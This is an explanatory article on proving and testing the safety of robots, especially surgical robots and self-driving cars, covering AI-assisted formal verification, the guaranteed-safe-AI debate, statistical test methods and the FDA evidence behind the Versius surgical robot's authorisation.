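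In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's Claude model had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and a company called Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to try to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they converted these tests automatically into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that the code met them for every input of up to 64 MB.

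The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One bug, in a widely used file-reading library called libexpat, could make the program write past the end of the memory set aside for its data.

The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the progress somewhat, because the seL4 proof shows that the program does what its specification requires. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude's proofs for the libraries show that each of 239 test programs would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs also assume a modelled processor and operating system. A library could pass and still compute the wrong answer. However,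 OpenNET reports that Claude also proved a stronger kind of property for one program, showing that the data-compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard.

People don't have to trust Claude to trust these proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program checks every step, so an invented argument fails and the AI has to try again.

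Checking a proof doesn't show whether the specification is right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to formalise the code of a software kit and obtained 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but don't think such a run shows that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They now consider choosing the model and specification the main bottleneck. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but notes that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

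The benefit for a robot is considerable. The instrument needs ordinary code to read the distance sensor, apply the filter and pass commands to the motors. This code includes the kind of connecting code where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs, and it may now be practical to verify. A proof could show that the filter always requests at least the braking that the rule requires, and that no malformed sensor message can crash it.

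The same tools could prove that the program running the learned policy multiplies and adds correctly. But that proof would hold for any set of weights, including random ones. A proof about the policy's behaviour would need its actual weights, a model of the arm and the tissue, and a description of what the camera might see. AI can help to write such models, but showing that they match a patient requires measurements. Large networks also still take a lot of computation to analyse, whether a person or an AI writes the proof.

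### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proofs much further with "guaranteed safe AI", which would require developers of powerful AI systems to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. It has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the outputs against both. It resembles a safety filter but uses a far more ambitious model of the plant.

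Andrew Dickson, one of the main critics, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody can describe the physical world precisely enough in symbols. For example, engineers formally checked the design of a computer for the Perseverance Mars lander but did not prove that the lander would touch down safely. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data needed to set up a sufficiently detailed model. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that the biology some of the proposals require is wildly beyond the state of the art.

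Part of the disagreement concerns what the proposal promises. Dickson takes its supporters to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 paper allows specifications that include probabilities, so that the guarantee can be a limit on the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for one such limit. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

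(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in 10,000 for the instrument and each step takes 0.05 seconds. Over 30 seconds, about the length of the longer rabbit operations, the formula guarantees a probability of about 94%. Over an hour, the guarantee drops below 0.1%. To guarantee 99.9% for an hour, ε would have to be about one in 72 million. The formula is pessimistic, since a slightly wrong model needn't lead to an accident. But engineers would need strong evidence for such a small ε, and the proof can't provide it.

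Ammann's best argument is that a model can be true without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is vague, but it is enough to prove that nothing will boil. Similarly, Ammann suggests that we could show a virus can't infect people without simulating a body, by checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. Ammann admits that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies and that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

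A surgical robot faces the same trade-off. If engineers treated every place that tissue might reach during breathing as forbidden, the model would be easy to defend, but the instrument might never get close enough to operate. An over-approximation is useful only if it still allows the robot to do its task, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts that supporters can find such models for the problems that matter. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds also objects that supporters discuss well-understood, closed settings when arguing that the method is feasible, but current and near-future AI in general when arguing that it is needed.

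Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who would rely on testing alone, since testing also depends on the assumption that future conditions will resemble past ones. But the assumptions behind a particular proof may still be inaccurate.

Supporters also want a runtime monitor to compare observations with the model and switch to a backup controller when the two don't match. Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is weak for robots because the guarantee depends on a condition, as in "if the arm can brake at 150 mm/s² or more, the tip never touches the tissue", and a monitor can check that condition while the robot works.

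The two sides disagree less about robots than they appear to. Ammann says the approach suits well-understood, non-chaotic systems, such as electrical grids, and is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. By that standard, proof is well suited to the motors and joints of a surgical arm, less suited to the tissue it operates on, and poorly suited to the surgeon's actions.

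Later events haven't settled the matter. The British research agency ARIA funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first and Ammann now leads. The programme originally focused on assurance for the control of physical systems. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* a broader toolkit that would also cover software and hardware, with a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. ARIA also dropped a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, because Dalrymple expected general AI models to acquire the necessary skills anyway.

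By May 2026, the programme had moved the £18 million meant for that work into tools and planned to start with applications in cybersecurity. Ammann attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress and fading prospects for an international agreement on verified gatekeepers, rather than to a failure to model the physical world. Still, Hatfield-Dodds had asked for a demonstration project, and a firewall would not test the disputed claim because its surroundings are mostly digital. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its goals still include physical systems with neural controllers. Ammann now expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools for checking them.

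## How much testing can show

A proof about a surgical arm relies on measured quantities, such as the arm's maximum braking, and many hazards can't be expressed as a formula. To find out how often the real machine fails, engineers have to run it and count the failures. How long they have to test depends mostly on how rare failures must be.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each approach of the instrument to the tissue is a trial, and that every trial fails with the same unknown probability p, whatever happened in the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is

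(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 100, a run of 50 clean trials would be unremarkable, with a probability of 61%. The probability of 300 in a row is just under 5%. After n clean trials, an engineer can therefore rule out every value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The limit is the value for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

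p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. To show that a robot's instrument touches the tissue in fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches, an engineer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure (29,956 by the exact formula). If the engineer decides beforehand to accept one failure, the test needs about 47,000 trials, and if two, about 63,000.

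The 95% means that a robot whose failure rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a robot which passed has a failure rate below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what people knew about the robot beforehand.

Small tests can rule out only high failure rates. The learned controller in the rabbit experiments operated on three animals. Even if all three operations count as free of failure, they exclude only failure rates above 63%. Sixteen simulator attempts without a failure exclude only rates above 17%.

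### Test-driving a car

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the rate for self-driving cars is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

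Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the rate to within 20% of its true value, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles. That would take the same hundred cars 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet matches human drivers on that measure. Halving the rate to be shown doubles the distance required, so safer cars are harder to assess.

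Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist quoted in Jones's mailing-list message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), agrees when the only evidence is distance driven without an accident. He adds that the calculation assumes that neither the car nor its conditions of use change.

Developers keep changing the software. When an engineer retrains a car's driving network, the earlier test miles come from a different system, so strictly the count restarts at zero. Conditions also change. A car with a clean record on dry, sunny roads may fail in snow, and a surgical robot that has operated only on healthy animals may fail on scarred tissue.

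The trials may also depend on one another. Suppose some tissue has a surface that misleads the sensor every time, and engineers make 1,000 approaches on each of 30 tissue samples without a failure. For this fault, the 30,000 trials count as only 30 independent ones, and the upper limit on the share of samples with such a surface is about 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates how much confidence remains when trials may be related. In its driving example, several failures in a row require more additional testing than the same number of failures spread out.

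### Searching for failures

Engineers can find failures in far fewer runs by choosing runs carefully. Falsification does this by searching for runs with a low robustness score, which for the instrument is the smallest distance d during a run.

Take a simple controller that starts full braking, at 200 mm/s², when its sensor reads 3 mm. The arm responds 85 milliseconds later. The approach speed v can be anything from 5 to 20 mm/s, and the sensor reads too high by e, which is at most 0.5 mm. By the equations of motion, the score is

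3 − e − 0.085v − v²/400

The search program has no access to this formula. It can only pick values of v and e, simulate a run and read the score:

1. It starts at v = 10 and e = 0, where the score is 1.9.
2. It tries a change to each input. Raising v to 15 lowers the score to 1.16, and raising e to 0.25 lowers it only to 1.65.
3. It keeps the more damaging change and continues in that direction. At v = 20, the score is 0.3.
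4. The speed is now at its maximum, so the program raises e. At e = 0.5, the score is −0.2, and the search has found a failure.

The search found a failure on its fifth run. About 1.5% of the possible combinations fail, so random testing would need nearly 70 runs on average to find one. The first four runs all passed, so pass-or-fail results alone would not have guided the search.

Real problems have many more inputs, and the score can have several low points. A search may settle at a low point that is still above 0 and miss a failure elsewhere, so engineers usually restart it from different inputs. The search may also find a failure that is too unlikely to matter, since the score doesn't account for how likely the inputs are.

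Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Researchers first applied it to aircraft collision avoidance, where random simulations rarely produce a collision. It builds up each run one step at a time:

1. The testing program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a movement of the tissue, and the simulator carries out the step.
2. The program adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to a running total, so unlikely disturbances lower the total most.
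3. If the run ends without a failure, the program subtracts a large penalty. The penalty is smaller if the run came close to failing.
4. Over many runs, reinforcement learning or a tree search finds the choices that lead to the highest total.

Suppose the instrument touches the tissue whenever the errors in five successive readings add up to 1 mm, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. A single error of 1 mm would cause a failure, and so would five errors of 0.2 mm. The run of small errors is about 22,000 times as likely, so an engineer would want to fix that problem first.

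### Importance sampling

Both kinds of search find examples of failure without estimating how often failures occur. Importance sampling does estimate the rate. The engineer makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator than they are in reality, and then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the change. If a situation x has probability P(x) in reality and q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate after n runs is

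(1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't.

For example, suppose the tissue jumps suddenly in 1 of every 10,000 approaches. The arm touches the tissue in 30% of those approaches and never in any others, so the true failure rate is 3 in 100,000. An engineer who doesn't know this rate simulates 1,000 approaches and makes the tissue jump in half of them. About 150 runs fail. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

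150 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00003

which is the right answer. Ordinary simulation would need about six million runs for the same precision.

The method works only if P is right. If the tissue really jumps once in 1,000 approaches, the estimate is ten times too low. A poor choice of q can also hide failures. In this example, a run without a jump has a weight of about 2. If one such run failed, the estimate would rise from 0.00003 to about 0.002. A rare kind of failure that the engineer didn't make more common can therefore account for most of the true failure rate and still be absent from the sample.

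Nobody can list by hand all the dangerous situations a car may meet in traffic. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to create them. The surrounding cars in their simulator mostly behave as cars do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network makes one of them do something awkward, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. Because the program has both this probability and the natural one, it can compute the weights needed to estimate how often crashes would happen in natural traffic.

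Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this kind of task because almost all the training data came from moments when nothing dangerous could happen. Feng and colleagues removed those moments and joined the remaining ones together. In a simpler trial problem, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned successfully.

In the main simulation, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in natural traffic and about once in 310 in the adversarial traffic, and the weighted results matched the natural crash rate. Estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in natural traffic and about 91,000 with the new method, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a simulated roundabout and ranged from a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold across all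 the experiments. The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks while its software reacted to simulated traffic, which let them stage near-collisions without endangering other drivers.

These savings are relative to the same simulator with natural traffic. If that traffic is unrealistic, the faster method produces the same wrong estimate in less time. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, treat the scarcity of dangerous events as a general problem for driving systems that learn from data, because it limits training as well as testing.

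The choice of trials also matters when each one needs a physical robot. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) evaluates policies with a limit of 100 real trials. A statistical model predicts how a policy will perform at untested camera angles, table heights and object positions, and a selection rule uses the predictions to pick the next trial. The paper compares six combinations of model and rule.

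### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Simulators have errors of their own, mainly unrealistic lighting and textures in the camera images and inaccurate contact forces and friction (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*). Differences in test rules can also make simulated and real results diverge. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (LBM Team at the Toyota Research Institute, 2025), robots turned a mug upright more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped each run after a fixed time, but a person supervising a real robot let it finish. When the team applied the same time limit to recordings of the real runs, the success rate fell to a level similar to that in simulation.

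Prediction-powered inference uses a few real trials to correct many simulated ones. The engineer recreates each real trial in the simulator, which gives a set of n pairs, and also simulates N further cases. The estimate of real performance is

(average of the N simulated results) + (average of real − simulated over the n pairs)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated cases. In 60 cases run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 48 times in simulation and 42 times in reality. The simulated success rate is 10 percentage points too high in these paired runs, so the corrected estimate of real-world success is 70%.

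The 60 real trials alone would also have given 70%, so the simulations are useful only if they make the estimate more precise. If the simulator was wrong in six of the pairs, each time by predicting a success that didn't happen, the standard error falls from 5.9 to 4.0 percentage points. Matching that without the simulator would take about 130 real trials. But if the simulated and real results agree no more often than chance, the standard error rises to about 8 points, and the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator. A simulator with the right average therefore helps only if it also predicts which cases will fail.

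Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that picks up objects. They made digital copies of about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took up to 2,100 more from a digital library. Their scoring included partial credit, for instance when the arm grasped an object but dropped it.

| Policy tested | Correlation between simulated and real scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
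| Trained on one object | 0.72 | more than 25% |
| General policy π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | more than 20% |
| General policy π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

Leaving out one starting position removed the entire benefit. The simulator correctly predicted that this position was harder than the others, but it couldn't predict the smaller differences that remained. Running more simulations doesn't solve the problem, because the differences between paired results limit the precision. In tests with up to 50,000 simulated cases, the improvement levelled off within the first 5,000.

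The statistical guarantee also requires the paired and additional cases to come from the same population. The additional objects came from a separate library, so the researchers had to filter out types of object that the real collection lacked. *Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation* (2026) applies the same formula to precise manipulation and builds the simulated copies with 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of reconstructing scenes from photographs.

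The method is suited to average performance, but rare accidents are much harder to correct for. If 60 pairs contain no accident in either world, the correction is 0, but by the rule of three, the real accident rate could still be as high as 5%.

### Comparing policies on real robots

Most hardware tests of learned policies aim only to find out whether one policy is better than another. Even that often takes more trials than researchers run. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points after 10 trials and 14 points after 50. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that ranks ten policies, runs each policy 10 times on each of 18 tasks. The 180 trials give a reasonable overall score for each policy, with a margin of about 7 points, but 10 trials are too few to measure performance on a single task precisely.

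The Toyota team's study set a higher standard. A large behaviour model is a policy trained on many different tasks, in this case with about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. To find out whether such training helps, the team compared these models with policies trained on a single task. It ran 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Each combination of task, policy and condition had 50 real trials and usually 200 simulated ones.

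The people running the robot did not know which policy they were testing. They placed the objects by matching the camera view to a stored image, then ran every policy from that arrangement in random order before setting up the next arrangement. Any change in lighting or wear on the gripper therefore affected all the policies about equally. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), which compares ways of fine-tuning such models, follows the same procedure.

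The evaluators filled in a checklist for each run, with questions such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff then rechecked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 runs. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases, and with 6.3% of the answers overall. An error rate of 2% hardly matters when policies succeed about half the time, but if a robot failed only once in 10,000 runs, wrong verdicts would far outnumber real failures.

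Across all tasks combined, the broadly trained models outperformed the single-task policies after the team fine-tuned them for each task. In setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task policy trained on all of them. But many differences on individual tasks were too small to detect with 50 trials. The team warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

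In this study, the team tested only one trained copy of each policy, so the results don't show how much a second training run would have changed them. After the trials, the team also found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so they checked the error's effect in simulation, where it was small under normal conditions.

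Researchers can run fewer trials by stopping once the answer is clear, but they need a statistical test designed for early stopping. An ordinary test allows a 5% risk of a false positive if the researcher checks the results once. If the researcher checks at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the result seems significant, the risk rises to about 14%. Adding trials because the first batch was inconclusive also raises this risk.

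In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) introduced STEP, a test that lets researchers check the results after every pair of trials. The researchers using it set a maximum number of trials and a total risk of, say, 5%, which the program spreads evenly over the trials. Before testing begins, the program computes which combinations of successes justify stopping at each check.

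In one comparison, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and the STEP test would have detected the difference after 19 trials of each. In another, a policy for wiping up spills succeeded in 80% of trials with a familiar towel and mug but in 28% with unfamiliar ones, and STEP detected the difference after eight trials of each kind. Two vision-language-action models placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and the test was inconclusive.

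A verdict of success or failure discards information, since a robot that completes nine-tenths of a task gets the same result as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a sequential test called N-SCORE that accepts partial scores between 0 and 1. It keeps a running quantity X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with a score of r₀ for the old policy and r₁ for the new one, the program updates it:

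new X = X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program sets using earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, X doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A researcher who stops when X reaches 20 and declares the new policy better therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false positive.

If ξ stays at 0.5 and, in every pair, the new policy completes 80% of the task and the old one 40%, X grows by a factor of 1.2 with each pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs. If only complete success counted, X would stay at 1 because neither policy finishes the task. On data that included more than 4,500 real trials, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests, and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential tests based only on success or failure.

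These methods help developers choose between policies, but they don't show that the better policy is safe. The Toyota team chose tasks hard enough for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. Partial credit measures only how much of a task a policy completes, so a surgical policy could score 0.9 for completing most of an operation and still injure the patient. Engineers would have to count injuries separately and apply the rule of three to them.

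### Using a proof to shorten a test

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian inference uses what people know about a robot before the test. An engineer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate, and when the test produces few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the estimated failure rate.

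Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less information from the engineer. The engineer states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the least favourable answer.

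Suppose the aim is to show that the failure rate is at most p, which is less strict than ε. After n trials without a failure, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε. It puts the remaining doubt, 1 − θ, just above p, where an unacceptable robot is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence that the failure rate is at most p:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

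For the instrument, let p be 1 in 10,000. Suppose a verified safety filter and other evidence make an engineer 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million. After about 7,500 clean trials, (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.99 and (1 − p)ⁿ is 0.47, so the confidence is

0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95

The engineer needs a quarter of the 30,000 trials that the rule of three requires. The saving depends heavily on θ.

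| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 80% | 15,700 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 10% | 51,900 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. With 90% prior confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the required test distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10% confidence, it rises to 476 million.

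In the top row of the table, an engineer who starts out 95% confident needs no trials, so an exaggerated belief can replace the test. A proof doesn't justify such confidence by itself, because θ concerns the failure rate of the whole robot, including its sensors and the unverified connecting code where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how many similar systems, with similar proofs, turned out to be as safe as expected after long use, but a new kind of surgical robot has no such record.

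A failure during the test greatly increases the amount of testing required. To support the claim that a car causes at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, again with 90% prior confidence, the formula requires about 190 million miles if there are no deaths and 3.9 billion if there is one. Even one death would have been very unlikely if the car were as safe as the engineers believed, so it is strong evidence against that belief.

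Software updates weaken the argument too. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles without a death, and its maker then releases a new version. If the maker is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, the new version still has to drive another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the original test. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city. Past a certain point, more miles without a death in the old version increase the number the new one must drive, because the longer record could also mean that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one isn't.

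A prior that is cautious for one question can be too optimistic for another, so each question needs its own worst-case prior. The prior used here is the least favourable for showing that the failure rate is below a limit, but using it to calculate the expected failure rate may give a result that is too low.

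## How medical robots are tested before they are sold

Showing that a new surgical robot fails less than once in 10,000 operations would take 30,000 failure-free trials on patients, which no maker can run. Makers instead combine many smaller tests, each aimed at different failures, and a regulator judges them together. For example, the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Versius Surgical System* publicly summarises the tests behind the October 2024 authorisation of the Versius, a robot from the British company CMR Surgical.

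The Versius robot has up to three arms for instruments and one for the endoscope, each on its own cart. The surgeon controls them from a console with two hand controllers. The FDA authorised the robot for removing gallbladders in adults aged 22 or older.

### Hazard analysis and software

Testing starts with a list of what could go wrong. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the maker describes the intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards and works out how each could lead to harm. The maker then estimates how severe and likely each harm is. For example, if a sensor fault makes an arm jerk in 1 of 10,000 operations, and 1 in 20 of those movements injures tissue, the injury occurs in about 1 in 200,000 operations.

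Under the standard, the maker decides in advance how much risk is acceptable. The maker then reduces any risk above that limit, preferably by removing the hazard from the design, such as by fitting a motor too weak to do damage. The next choice is a protective device, such as a brake or a safety filter. Warnings and training are the last resort. The analysis passes if every remaining risk is either within the limit or outweighed by the medical benefit. It can't cover a hazard that nobody thought of, and for a new machine many of the probabilities are guesses.

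The Versius's separate carts create some hazards that a one-piece robot doesn't have. Staff can trip over a cable, knock an arm or tip a cart, and each of these risks led to later tests.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, sorts software by the worst harm that a failure could cause:

- Class A software can't contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury.
- Class B software could contribute to an injury that is not serious.
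- Class C software could contribute to death or serious injury.

To choose the software's safety class, the maker assumes that the software will fail, because nobody can estimate the probability of an unknown bug. Protection outside the software, such as a mechanical stop, can lower the class. For every class, the maker writes down requirements, tests the finished system and tracks problems. Class B adds a documented architecture and tests of the individual parts, and class C adds a detailed design for each part.

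A maker meets the standard by producing complete records that link every requirement to a passed test. The standard sets no limit on the number of bugs. The FDA has its own two levels of software documentation, and it required the higher one for the Versius because a software flaw could directly kill or severely injure a patient. CMR submitted the specifications, the architecture, a hazard analysis, test results and a list of known bugs it had not fixed.

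This process finds software that departs from its requirements. It is much less effective at finding a wrong requirement or a sequence of events that no tester tried. Deliberate attacks need separate tests, such as penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* reports that the maker of the da Vinci listed penetration testing in an application for new instruments that the FDA cleared in March 2026.

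### Electrical safety and bench tests

IEC 60601-1 is the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment. Its central rule is that a device must stay safe when any single protection fails. In one test, a laboratory measures the current that leaks into the patient, introduces a fault and measures again. For parts that may touch the heart, the limit is 10 microamps in normal use and 50 microamps with a fault.

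IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for surgical robots, for example on unintended movement. CMR also tested the Versius against related standards for alarms, endoscopes, electrosurgery and radio interference. Most of these tests have a clear pass mark, but they aren't designed to find dangerous combinations of independent faults, and an electrically safe robot can still move to the wrong place.

Bench tests check how a robot moves. Engineers run the finished robot without a patient and compare its performance with limits they chose beforehand. The table shows some of the tests in the FDA's summary.

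| Test | What the engineers checked |
|---|---|
| Arm movement | The arms reach the whole intended workspace |
| Instrument movement | The instruments move accurately, with little unintended motion |
| Latency | The delay in each direction of movement is within limits |
| Droop | After a single fault, the instrument doesn't sink or press down under gravity |
| Stability | The cart withstands being pushed |
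| Simulated use | The arms keep working throughout a full, worst-case operation |
| Heat | The effect of the electric current on tissue is acceptable |

The Versius surgical robot passed all of its tests. However, the summary gives neither the limits nor the measurements, so an outsider can't tell how quickly the robot responds.

Other laboratory tests covered cleaning, sterilisation, damage during shipping and whether the materials irritate or poison tissue. None of these tests showed how the robot performs when tissue bleeds or when a tired surgeon misreads the screen.

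### Pigs, cadavers and surgical teams

Animal studies test robots on bodies that bleed, breathe and heal. Surgeons used the final version of the Versius to remove the gallbladders of six pigs and perform hysterectomies on six others. In each group, researchers examined three pigs immediately after surgery and let three recover for about four weeks, long enough for a burn or a poorly closed wound to show. They assessed the animals' health, the condition of the tissue and the robot's performance. They found no adverse effects, and the robot performed all its functions.

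Twelve operations without a failure rule out only failure rates above 22%. Animal studies are meant to find common problems, and the animals may not have the inflammation and scarring that make human gallbladder operations difficult.

The choice of animal test also depends on the hazard. Ottava, a robot from Johnson & Johnson, has arms built into an operating table that can tilt while the instruments are inside the patient. In its July 2026 order, the FDA required animal tests to measure how much this movement injures the body wall where the instruments enter.

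Makers test robots with users to find mistakes that the design encourages. IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, requires the maker to identify the tasks in which an error could cause harm. The maker improves the design through small trials and then runs a final test with people like the intended users. For the Versius, a surgical robot, 16 surgical teams operated on cadavers in a simulated operating room. The surgeons had received three days of training and the other staff two.

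This kind of test has no fixed pass rate. Evaluators look at each error and decide whether the design caused it and whether a change would prevent it. All 16 teams completed the required tasks, and the FDA reported no pattern of errors. But if one team in 20 would make a particular mistake, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 teams would make it. The test also differs from real surgery because cadavers don't bleed, and people who have just been trained and know they are being watched may be unusually careful.

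### Sixty gallbladder patients

CMR's evidence on gallbladder surgery came from two studies of 30 patients each. The main measure of effectiveness was how often the surgeon had to abandon the robot for another technique. The main measure of safety was the number of serious complications within 30 days.

| | Poland | India |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 30 | 30 |
| Surgeons | 3, new to robotic surgery | 1, with over 500 earlier gallbladder operations on the Versius |
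| Average operating time | 90 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Operations completed with the robot | 29 | 30 |
| Patients with serious complications | 1 | 0 |

In the remaining Polish operation, the patient's anatomy was difficult and the surgeon switched to open surgery. That patient later had two serious complications, but the summary does not attribute either to the robot. To support using the robot for stitching, CMR also submitted data on 60 hysterectomies. None of the wounds closed with the robot had reopened after 42 days.

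The gallbladder studies can rule out only frequent harm. If the robot seriously injured one patient in 50, there would be a 30% chance of seeing no such injury in 60 operations. Neither study had a comparison group, and 30 days is too short to reveal late complications.

The patients were also healthier than many who will need the operation. The studies excluded people with cancer, severe obesity, uncontrolled high blood pressure or diabetes with high blood sugar. Their average body mass index was about 27, compared with 30 among American gallbladder patients.

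Besides considering these 60 patients, the FDA reasoned that the steps of the operation are the same as with other robots and with ordinary keyhole surgery, whose risks surgeons already know. The laboratory tests addressed most of what was new about the Versius, such as its separate carts. This reasoning works for a robot that copies a surgeon's hand movements, but it would be much weaker for a learned controller, which might choose a different movement from the one a surgeon would make.

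Some evidence comes only after a robot is sold. Cedars-Sinai's *Post-Market Clinical Study to Evaluate the Versius Surgical System* describes a study of Versius in American gallbladder patients.

### Three routes to the American market

How much evidence a maker needs depends partly on the legal route. American law puts medical devices into three classes, with the riskiest in class III.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show | Usual evidence |
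|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the older one | Laboratory, software and user tests, with animal or patient studies if the differences call for them |
| De Novo | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | Controls on this type of device give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | For surgical robots, the whole sequence described above |
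| Premarket approval | The device is in class III | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence | Normally clinical trials, plus a review of manufacturing |

To be substantially equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as an older device, called the predicate. The new device may use different technology only if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

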